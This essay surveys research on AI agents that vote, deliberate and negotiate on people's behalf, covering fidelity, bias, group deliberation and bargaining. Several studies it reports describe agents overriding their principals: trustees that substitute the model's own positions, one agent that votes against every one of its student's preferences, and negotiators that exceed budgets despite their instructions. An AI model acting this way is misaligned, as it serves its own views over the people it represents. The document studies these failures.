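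Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because this removes random slips but not mistakes the model makes every time. Telling it to be fair didn't help either, and could double the error for a group. Leaving facts out of the voter's profile sometimes did help. Removing education cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, and removing gender cut its largest error for either gender by 42%, with no loss of accuracy. But removing race increased the average group error by more than 40%. Some facts seem to help a model predict a voter's choices, while others mostly lead it to stereotype, and it is hard to tell which are which without checking against real votes.

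### The same outcome instead of the same vote

Fidelity gives every vote equal weight, whether or not the vote affects the outcome. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose a different target, which is for the group to reach the outcome it would have reached with the person present.

A delegate that matches its principal's votes more often can still change more of a group's decisions. Suppose Marta belongs to a five-member tenants' committee that takes ten votes, and she can send one of two delegates. The first would match her on nine votes (90% fidelity), but its one mistake comes when the other four members are split two against two, so it changes the decision. The second would match her on only seven (70% fidelity), but the other members are unanimous on the three votes it gets wrong, so every decision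 is the same as if Marta had been there.

The target can be stricter than matching votes, because people also shape the proposals they vote on. Suppose Marta would have gone to the meeting about the bus tax and persuaded everyone to exempt food, but would have voted yes even if she had failed. A delegate that votes yes on the original text matches her vote but leaves the pensioner paying more for groceries.

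It is still easier to meet than a demand for a perfect copy of Marta. Jarrett and colleagues prove that anything a perfect copy achieves meets their target, and that a delegate can meet it without being a copy if some of what she says has no effect on the result. It needn't use her words or make her jokes. To score a set of delegates, they ask how much the participants would value the result with the real people and with the delegates, and take the largest difference across the decision procedures under study:

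gap = max |value of the result with the people − value with the delegates|.

A gap of zero means that the delegates are as good as the people, whichever procedure the group uses.

Researchers tested whether models could stand in for people, using records from 2,290 people in Britain who had used the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement and revises it in response to criticism. They fine-tuned models on criticisms written by 1,828 of these people, then had the models write criticisms for the other 462, based on each person's opinion. A separate model estimated how far each person would have agreed with the revised statement. Estimated agreement dropped markedly when models without this training replaced the people, but fell little or not at all with the fine-tuned models. For example, one participant wanted a wealth tax, but not one so severe that rich people would leave. The larger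 fine-tuned model wrote a criticism making the same point, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

This is a good result for one step of one procedure, but a model judged it, not the people themselves. The Habermas Machine also tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest, so replacing a single participant made little difference, whichever model wrote the replacement. This shows a weakness in the target. Any delegate meets it, even one that votes at random, when one person's presence doesn't change the outcome. That is true of almost everyone in a city election, so the target is useful there only if one replaces all the voters at once and checks whether their delegates err in the same direction. Jarrett and colleagues built their models for simulations and don't recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

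### Misreading the parties

A delegate can understand what its principal wants and still vote wrongly because it misunderstands the options. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models which party 36,300 invented voters should support in Japan's 2026 lower-house election. Changing a voter's position on a policy moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic traits moved them by at most 7. The models were therefore responding to what voters said they wanted, as a delegate should.

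But the models sent voters with left-leaning positions overwhelmingly to the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats. Several other parties had similar positions on the issues in the test, so a good match would have spread these voters among them. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall thinks the cause may be what the models can read. The Communist Party's newspaper is free online and looks like ordinary journalism, while major Japanese newspapers block the software that gathers text for AI. Asked to sort thirty web addresses into news and public relations, the models recognised the big newspapers and broadcasters every time but often classified the party's site as independent news.

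Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used real voters. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. It saw each person's position on taxes, immigration and climate on a scale from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza compared its advice with a formula much like those behind voting-advice websites, which recommends the party at the smallest distance from the voter:

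distance = w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|.

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is the importance the voter gives the issue.

The weight given to each issue can decide which party best matches a voter. Suppose Marta puts herself at 8 on taxes and 4 on immigration. The first party stands at 7 and 8, and the second at 5 and 4. If taxes have an importance of 5 for her and immigration 2, her distance is 5 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13 from the first party and 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15 from the second, so the first is closer. If both issues have an importance of 3, the distances are 15 and 9, so the second is closer. A delegate that knows all her opinions but not how much she cares about each issue could pick the wrong party.

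Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of the voters. For a slim majority, it recommended a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had chosen, but it risked making the match worse for just over 10%. People with little interest in politics or little formal education gained the most. Defenders of delegates most want to help these people, so the result supports the defenders' case, although people also choose parties for reasons beyond these three issues.

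The errors were politically skewed here too. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a left-wing one. In Japan the models had favoured the far left. A general political bias in language models can't easily explain both results, and a voter who gets a recommendation has no simple way to tell which kind of error it reflects.

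### The trustee's arithmetic

So far the delegate has been trying to vote as its principal would. The trustees that Fulay and colleagues tested in *From Delegates to Trustees* weighed each invented voter's short-run and long-run interests instead. The model scored both from 0 to 100, for a yes and for a no. With w as the weight on the short run, the total for each option is

U = w × u_short + (1 − w) × u_long,

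and the trustee votes for the option with the higher total.

Suppose the model gives a yes vote on the bus line a score of 40 for Marta in the short run, because of the tax, and 80 in the long run, because of new customers. A no vote scores 60 in the short run and 50 in the long run. If the short-run weight w is 0.8, yes totals 48 and no totals 58, so the trustee votes no. If w is 0.2, yes totals 72 and no totals 52, so it votes yes. The vote changes at w = 0.6.

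Another version of the trustee scores six consecutive five-year periods and multiplies the score by a factor δ for each period of delay:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + δ⁴u₄ + δ⁵u₅.

The last period counts for 3% as much as the first if δ is 0.5, and 59% as much if δ is 0.9.

Even if Marta chose w or δ herself, she would not fully control a trustee, because the model would still supply the scores. If the model tends to rate bus lines as good for people, it will probably predict long-run benefits for her, and the more weight she puts on the long run, the more her vote depends on the model's assumptions.

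The results fit this worry. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position, with no voter in mind. On contested issues such as abortion and the minimum wage, GPT-4o's predictions of how the voters would vote agreed with its own position 63% of the time. When it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long run, agreement rose to 83%. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, and it also rose for the two smaller models tested.

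Republicans and people with low incomes were affected most. Across the models, the votes a model predicted Republicans would cast on contested issues agreed with its own position 19% of the time, while the votes it cast as their trustee agreed 62% of the time. For Democrats, agreement fell from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

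The case for trustees is that they also moved towards the experts on matters where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. On these issues, Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' own positions already matched the experts' on every one of these issues, so any move towards the experts was also a move towards the model. Distinguishing good judgement from bias would require an issue on which the experts agree and the model starts out wrong. The voters were also fictional, with biographies written by GPT-4o, so they cannot be asked whether the trustee served them well.

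### When there is no answer to match

Sometimes a principal doesn't know what she wants. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew found that on many issues they "were not sure" what they thought. Conversation with an agent could help, as when one told its student that he wanted companies to be transparent but not constrained. This was right, though he had never put it that way. At other times, they felt they were letting Claude do the thinking.

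Suppose a ballot asks Marta about borrowing money for storm drains, a subject she has never considered. Her delegate could guess from her other views, ask her, abstain, or work out what she would think if she studied the question. Fulay and colleagues hope that shareholders' AI representatives will eventually work out what shareholders would think in this way. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition", the choices people would make if they were better informed and more rational. It is appealing, but the model has to reason on Marta's behalf, which brings back the trustee's problem. None of these experiments tested whether a model can do this accurately, but researchers could do so by having people study an issue for a weekend and checking whether their delegates had predicted their conclusions.

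Asking Marta is safer, provided she answers before the delegate shows her its guess. If she sees the guess first, she may accept it because it sounds reasonable, and the delegate's record will show a perfect match on a question where its guess determined her answer. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, avoided this problem in an experiment on workplace policies. People who used their system voted on a proposal and wrote down their reasons before they saw any predictions. Those whom an AI had interviewed then saw where it had placed them and could correct it. Marta's delegate could do the same with a few questions each year to learn on which subjects she can trust it.

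Guessing is the easiest option for everyone, but it may do the most harm. If the delegate estimates a 55% chance that Marta favours the drains, its guess is barely better than chance, but its yes vote counts as much as one from an engineer who has read the plans. Suppose 10,000 residents have no opinion on the drains and their delegates all run on a model with a slight bias towards public works. All 10,000 votes could then be yes, and the model's bias would decide a close election.

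## What happens when delegates deliberate with each other

Delegates that know nothing about storm drains might vote better after hearing from the delegates of people whose streets flood. But deliberation also creates a new risk, that a delegate may drop its principal's view and adopt another. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026, in some experiments with simulated people and others with real people.

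### From an interview to a group statement

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) calls the site the first of its kind.

If Marta signs up, her agent interviews her about her views. It writes whatever seems worth keeping into a memory, a plain text document that it keeps from one deliberation to the next. She chooses how often the agent looks for open deliberations. When it finds one that its notes about her seem to cover well enough, it joins and writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf. She may not know that the deliberation exists. She can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews her about that topic first.

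The agent can read everyone's opinions. If an important position seems to be missing, it may propose a candidate statement for the whole group to endorse. It then ranks all the candidates from best to worst, and the site combines the agents' rankings to pick a winner. The site recalculates the winner whenever something changes, rather than in rounds. When an agent adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent looks at it. Marta can edit her agent's memory, opinions, statements and rankings at any time.

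The interview gives the agent a good deal of power over what counts as her view. Low and Duys use the example of a proposal to ban social media for children under 15. The same parent will tend to favour the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and to oppose it if the agent asks whether governments should control how teenagers use the internet.

### Three voters and three options

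Habermolt picks its winner by the Schulze method, which compares the options two at a time. Say the agents of Marta, the hospital cleaner and the pensioner must choose between paying for the bus line with a sales tax, paying for it with parking fees, and not building it. They rank the options like this:

| Agent of | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cleaner | Tax | Parking fees | No line |
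| Marta | Parking fees | Tax | No line |
| The pensioner | No line | Parking fees | Tax |

Each option is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. But Marta and the pensioner prefer parking fees to the tax, and Marta and the cleaner prefer parking fees to having no line. An option that beats every other one wins, and parking fees beat both alternatives by two votes to one, so the group's statement supports them.

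Sometimes no option beats all the others. Perhaps Marta would rather have no bus than a tax, and the pensioner, who parks at the clinic every week, dislikes the fees even more than the tax. Then the tax beats the fees, the fees beat no line, and no line beats the tax, all by two to one. The Schulze method handles such a circle by comparing chains of victories, rating each chain by the victory with the fewest votes behind it. Here every victory has two votes behind it, so the three options tie and the group needs another rule, such as drawing lots.

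With more agents, the victories usually differ in size. If four agents rank the options as the cleaner's does, three as Marta's now does and two as the pensioner's now does, the tax beats the fees 6–3, the fees beat no line 7–2, and no line beats the tax 5–4. The chain from the tax through the fees to no line has a strength of 6, the smaller of 6 and 7. The strongest chain in the other direction is no line's direct victory over the tax, with a strength of 5. The tax therefore ranks above no line, despite losing to it head to head. The tax also ranks above the fees, again by 6 to 5, so it wins. In effect, the method drops the weakest victory in the circle.

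Habermolt calls the winner a "consensus statement", but the method produces a winner (or a tie) however much people disagree. In the first example, the pensioner didn't want a bus line at all.

### Similar opinions, vague statements and absent users

When Low and colleagues analysed the site, 159 agents had taken part and it held 2,404 opinions from 140 deliberations. The researchers measured how alike the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without involving the user, averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all those agents had substantial notes on their users.

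Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Some users ran their own agents outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, and these agents' opinions were just as similar (0.747). The similarity therefore probably isn't caused by one particular model.

The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions can also be accurate, since neighbours do agree on some things. But this is the pattern one would expect if agents filled the gaps in their notes with opinions the model tends to produce.

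Habermolt's winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared them with statements from nine other methods in ten deliberations, and had two language models rate how actionable each statement was from 1 to 5. A 2 means the statement names a kind of action but not who should take it, and a 4 means a civil servant could draft a regulation from it. Habermolt's statements averaged 2.2 from one model and 1.5 from the other. When a single model read all the opinions and wrote the most specific position that appeared to have majority support, its statements averaged 3.9 and 2.9.

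Low and colleagues think there is a trade-off, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. To test this, they had the judges also decide, for each agent, whether each method's statement represented the user better than a standard comparison statement. Habermolt's statements won 62% of these comparisons according to the first judge and 93% according to the second, while the specific statements won 26% and 87%. The first judge therefore found a steep trade-off and the second hardly any, and the users themselves were not asked.

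Users seldom checked what their agents had written. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one, although the site emails users each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Some users toned down claims, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting". The site may be partly to blame for the stronger wording, since it instructs agents not to hedge. Others added a view that the agent had left out. One user wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

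Even a successful correction changes only what the agent writes afterward. Opinions it has already posted elsewhere stay wrong until the user finds and fixes each one, so the more an agent posts, the more its user may have to correct. Low and Duys think people don't check what their agents write because nothing depends on the result. They also warn that an agent nobody corrects comes to reflect the company that built its model.

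### What gives a delegate influence

Habermolt's agents read and rank, but they don't argue with one another. Anthis and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, had representatives they call "pluralistic agents" talk with each other while a separate "Policy Writer" agent drafted and revised the group's policy.

In the first attempt, the delegates agreed too easily. Agents representing simulated people held 1,000 deliberations to write rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents, and every deliberation ended at the earliest point the software allowed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups where they had no delegate, so representation explains only part of their satisfaction. Most groups wrote similar policies, and 916 of them required human approval for some kinds of action.

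The researchers therefore switched to budgets. Each group divided 100% of a budget among four priorities, so more for one meant less for another. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares a principal wants and g₁ to g₄ are the shares in the group's final budget, the delegate's success is

similarity = 100 − ½(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|).

If Marta wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 100 minus 20, or 80.

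Across 5,947 of these deliberations, again with simulated principals, the researchers randomly varied what the principals told their delegates. Delegates got budgets closer to their principals' wishes when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later in each round. Stating the principal's true figures also helped, as did asking for more than the principal wanted, though by less. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 gave delegates the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Whether a delegate argued in logical steps or appealed to emotion made no measurable difference.

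Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations among delegates that all ran on Google's Gemini models, and they report effect sizes for this version. The final budgets were 75.0% similar to what the principals wanted, compared with 68.8% when a principal had no delegate, so having a delegate raised similarity by about 6 points. Speaking last instead of first raised it by 1.75 points, every ten extra words per message by 0.36, and each step towards less cooperation on a ten-point scale by 0.34. If that last effect is the same at every step, moving from the most cooperative setting to the least raises similarity by about 3 points, half as much as having a delegate.

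Anyone who learns this has a reason to make her delegate long-winded and stubborn. If everybody does so, the advantages mostly cancel out and the discussion gets worse. A city could easily cap message length and rotate the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns to use when it likes. Stubbornness is harder to ban, because some principals want their delegates to hold firm.

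### Delegates that change sides

Other delegates give in too easily. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten simulated people firm opinions on subsidies for electric cars, five in favour and five against. The agents discussed the subsidies for twenty rounds, in groups that each ran on a single model. This is how many were still on their original side at the end:

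| Model | Still on the same side |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% |

When the agents answered the survey each round without discussion, all of them stayed on their side. Whether Marta's delegate still represents her by the end of a long meeting may therefore depend on which model the provider chooses. Claude Opus 5 was the most influential model in the budget experiment but the most likely to change sides in this one. The setups differ, though, since the budget groups mixed five models.

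A delegate that changes sides may have heard a good argument, one that might have changed Marta's mind too. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respond to what others say. Six simulated Korean citizens debated a policy for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of them changed position, depending on the model. The study then reran the debates, letting each agent see only its own earlier messages. For five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place. With the study's main model, it also made little difference on six of seven questions whether a group started out unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. The agents seem to have moved toward a particular answer regardless of what the others said.

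This seems inconsistent with the experiment on car subsidies, where agents kept their positions unless they took part in a discussion. One likely explanation is that the agents who kept their positions there wrote nothing between surveys, while Jang and colleagues' isolated agents kept writing arguments. Writing may be enough to change an agent's position. The people in the car experiment also had firmer opinions.

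Jang and colleagues found that a one-line reminder of the agent's starting position stopped most of the movement. This helps when a delegate should stick to its instructions. But a provider can also make millions of delegates more or less willing to change position by editing a sentence that the people they represent may never see.

Reading the transcript wouldn't tell Marta which kind of delegate she had. When Jang and colleagues compared debates in which nobody changed sides with debates in which about half the agents did, the first kind scored at least as well on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to others. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, also argues that polite and well-reasoned discussion is poor evidence of real deliberation. He uses a measure from political science that compares every pair of participants. It takes the correlation between the two people's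 ratings of the arguments and the correlation between their rankings of the policies, and finds the gap between the two. The group's score is

1 − 2 × (the average gap).

Deliberation can be scored by how closely people's agreement on policy matches their agreement on the arguments. If two people's ratings of the arguments correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.3 and their score is 0.4. People who disagree completely about policy can still score 1 if they disagree just as much about the arguments. Successful citizens' assemblies reliably raise this score. In 1,980 discussions among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real assemblies, it rose only a little, and mainly on practical rather than ethical questions. The AI groups also had only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and giving the agents personas did not make them deliberate like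 people.

Delegates of real people should bring more variety, although Habermolt suggests they may bring less than one would hope. Jang and colleagues came closest to checking agents against people who had deliberated. They built agents from the survey records of 498 people from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents matched neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

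### A legislature with play money

Hall's students at Stanford then put their agents in a simulated legislature, which Hall, Fleming and Mayhew describe in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The agents voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had a hundred tokens and could make public statements or pay other agents for their votes. Software enforced the deals. Students could read their own agent's reasoning as it happened but could not intervene.

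Vote trading can help a principal. Marta might give up her vote on park benches, which she hardly cares about, to win support for the bus line. One agent similarly sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this was the part of the session that best matched what he wanted. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew admit that the trade may have been a fluke. Many of the other agents paid tokens to agents that were going to vote their way anyway.

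One student's agent voted against all of the student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had taught it what she thought but not how strongly she felt, so it had little reason to keep its position when others objected.

Chance could explain some of this, even without pressure from other agents. When they voted alone, the agents had matched their students' votes only 62% of the time. If each vote had a 38% chance of being wrong, an agent would get all three wrong about 5% of the time, so a class of thirty would have one or two such agents on average. The class also ran the legislature only once, with tokens that were worthless outside the room. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew think the low stakes are a serious flaw, because real legislators trade votes with their careers at risk.

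More sessions might not help if the agents make their own rules. In an earlier project, Hall let agents write a constitution while they divided a budget of tokens. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under two hundred words to almost ten thousand, and nearly all the agents' debates were about procedure.

### What the people represented got out of it

Deliberative democrats object that someone who sends a delegate misses the experience that would have changed her mind. Anthis and colleagues' experiment with 746 Americans bears on this directly. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different AI policy topic each time:

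- **Taking part directly:** the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing members of the public and other representatives.
- **Being represented:** an agent asked the participant three questions, then argued for their priorities in a discussion with other agents while the participant followed along.
- **A single AI:** the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

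On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by a delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. They thought being represented was about as fair as taking part. Anthis and colleagues write that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches a separate questionnaire, but on the ten-point scale delegates closed just over half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

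Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part directly. They may have liked speaking for themselves. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and people with more assertive agents liked being represented more. But another participant found it hard to keep up with the bots when taking part directly.

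"Direct" participation in this study meant talking with machines. No participant discussed anything with another person, so the 7.6 doesn't apply to a town meeting or a citizens' assembly. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare being represented with an imagined discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. Enríquez and colleagues regard meeting in person as the best form of deliberation because it builds empathy and trust, though they cite evidence that well-designed online discussions can do about as well.

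The participants' own views changed in all three processes. Their preferred division of the budget changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when they were represented. The difference is statistically significant but small, which counts against the strongest version of the objection, that people with delegates learn nothing from the debate. But no participants divided the same budget twice with nothing in between, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. The figures also don't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons, and views changed even with the single AI, which involved no debate.

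Researchers also paid these participants to follow their agent's discussion and asked for their reactions after every round. On Habermolt, where users were free to ignore their agents, few ever corrected one. So people can probably get much of the benefit of a written discussion by reading the one their delegate takes part in, but reading it takes some of the time the delegate was supposed to save. Low and Duys accept that people may lose civic habits if agents do their arguing, and they defend delegates mainly for decisions in which people now take no part. None of these experiments lasted long enough, or followed people closely enough outside the experiment, to find out whether those with delegates stop going to meetings.

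No one had much to lose, either. No city adopted the budgets, and nothing happened to the companies whose proposals the students' agents voted on. With real money involved, users might check their delegates more carefully, but other people would also try harder to manipulate the delegates. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation. The instructions in that study also barred delegates from accepting or rejecting a proposal on anyone's behalf, which a delegate would have to do to negotiate Marta's rent without her.

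## Bargaining between delegates of unequal ability

When Marta's cheap delegate negotiates her rent, the landlord's agent may run on a better model, in which case Kulveit expects her delegate to lose. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a friendlier version of this contest, held in December 2025, in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings for real money.

### Sixty-nine employees and a broken bicycle

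Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings in the office chat system, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language. Nobody could step in or approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. The employees learned which market was real, and that the models had differed, only after answering a survey.

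For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. The price differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05, which is a fairer comparison than the median of $12 because expensive items weigh heavily in an average of dollar amounts. The differences could be much larger on single items. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the advantage may come from finding keener buyers rather than from haggling.

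The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance, though with so few people the survey could have missed a modest preference. But participants saw all four sets of results, which a real customer never would. If customers can't tell a weak delegate from a strong one, its provider has little reason to improve it.

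Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect either. Some employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to start with very low offers. The aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for that, the remaining difference was not significant. So the prices people gave their agents may have mattered more than the tone they asked for, unless the aggressive sellers owned better things.

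The participants had little reason to bargain hard, because they were volunteers who would meet their trading partners at work and their employer supplied the money. A landlord's agent would presumably press a weak opponent harder. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has an interest in finding that the better one gets better deals, though researchers elsewhere have found similar gaps.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices had agents trade books for them. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and again the choice of model affected the bargaining more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A longer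 chat would take some of Marta's time but cost her no money, and it might help her more than an agent that bargains better.

### Profits and losses in simulated markets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and houses, with each model playing buyer and seller against every other. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, as estimated by GPT-4o, and the buyer's agent had a budget. More capable models generally got better prices in both roles. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

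The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Some agents also lost their principals money through plain mistakes:

- Buyers' agents went over budget, and sellers' agents sold below cost, although their instructions forbade both.
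- Buyers' agents sometimes offered more than the retail price.
- Some negotiations went round in circles without reaching a deal.
- Agents with generous budgets settled too early. Those with smaller budgets got larger discounts on the same goods.

The last mistake puts Marta in an awkward position. If she tells her delegate that she can afford $1,550, it may stop haggling too soon. If she says $1,480 is her limit, it may turn down a flat at $1,500 that she would have taken.

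Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models on a business contract in which a buyer who knows how well some goods will sell negotiates quantity and payment with a seller who doesn't. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 also held out somewhat longer as a seller, for 2.46 rounds of offers compared with 2.03.

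Liang and Xu report how much of the surplus the buyer received in each pairing:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

When the other side uses GPT-5.2, upgrading from the small model to the large one gives a buyer only 2.7 more points but a seller 14.4 more. When the other side uses GPT-5-mini, the same upgrade gives a buyer 10.4 more points and a seller 6.7 more. Averaged over both opponents, the better model helped sellers more, as in the consumer markets, although in Project Deal it helped both sides about equally. If the pattern held outside simulations, Marta would gain more from a strong delegate when selling her labour than when renting a flat, but the evidence for that is limited.

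Mixed pairs in this experiment created about as much value as matched pairs, so GPT-5-mini's principal got a smaller share of about the same total. A larger total could have left the weaker side better off despite its smaller share.

The oldest models made the most serious mistakes. In 19.2% of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, although its instructions told it to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. Nearly all these deals involved two models that don't reason step by step before they answer. Cheap delegates should stop making this mistake as they improve. Until then, a few lines of code can check an offer against Marta's limit before her delegate accepts it.

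### When the better model doesn't win

Liang and Xu also had the best models from three companies negotiate with one another. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was about as good as its rivals at finding contracts with a large total surplus when it negotiated with a copy of itself. But when it sold to the other companies' models, it kept only 27% of the surplus, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who picked a delegate from a general ranking of models could therefore end up with a very capable one that concedes too much.

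The rate at which each side lost value from delay had a still larger effect. Both agents' prompts included how much each side would lose per round. In the contests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they lost 10% a round and sellers lost 60%. When these rates were reversed, buyers got about 26%. Replacing the models on both sides changed the split by only 17 percentage points.

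In Rubinstein's theory, more patient bargainers get a larger share of the surplus. The results fit this pattern, but the patient agents exploited their advantage less than the theory predicts. Across all nine models, impatient buyers who faced patient sellers got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the theoretical benchmark. This restraint protects people in a weak bargaining position, but nothing obliges providers to preserve it.

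Marta might get a better deal by telling her delegate to act as though she could wait all year. Liang and Xu found that a principal sometimes earned more by giving an agent a level of patience other than her own, and that the best level depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. But their prompts gave both agents the patience levels, so neither had reason to doubt them. A landlord's agent could check Marta's supposed patience by looking up when her lease ends.

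A delegate may also fail to use the leverage it has. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People in the same position typically settled at $230,000. The models often settled at one of the two limits, regardless of which side had the stronger bargaining position. In one version, two of the four models typically settled at $235,000, the buyer's limit, even though the buyer had a strong alternative.

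Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't bargain better. Their test is weak evidence for this, because all four models were small and each negotiated only with a copy of itself, so none of them could beat another. The finding about alternatives is more worrying, because a $4,000 job offer from another shop raises Marta's pay only if her delegate brings it up and is prepared to accept it.

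Newer agents have related weaknesses. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about what the other side cared about. The agents understood it early and accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents against a simulated opponent whose limits and habits the researchers knew exactly. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they got. A delegate that always reaches a deal may therefore be a poor negotiator, and its principal couldn't tell from the deal alone.

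Who writes an agent's instructions can also matter, despite what Anthropic found. In *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and who had written an agent's instructions often mattered more than what information the agent had. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), the economists call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between agents in which warmth was important to success, while dominant agents got more for themselves in the deals they made.

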